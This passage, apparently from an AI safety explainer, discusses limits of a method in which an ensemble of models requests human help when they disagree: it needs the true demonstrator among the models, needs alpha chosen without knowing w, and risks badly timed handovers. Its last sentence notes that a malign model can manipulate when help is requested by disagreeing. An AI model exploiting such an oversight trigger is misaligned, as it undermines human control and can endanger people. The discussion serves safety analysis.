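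Even with a manageable number of requests, the method needs the true demonstrator, or something very close, to be among the models. The designers must also choose α without knowing w. Badly timed requests can be dangerous too. A self-driving car that asks its passenger to take over mid-swerve may cause the crash it was trying to avoid. A malign model can influence this timing, because its disagreement with other models can trigger a request.
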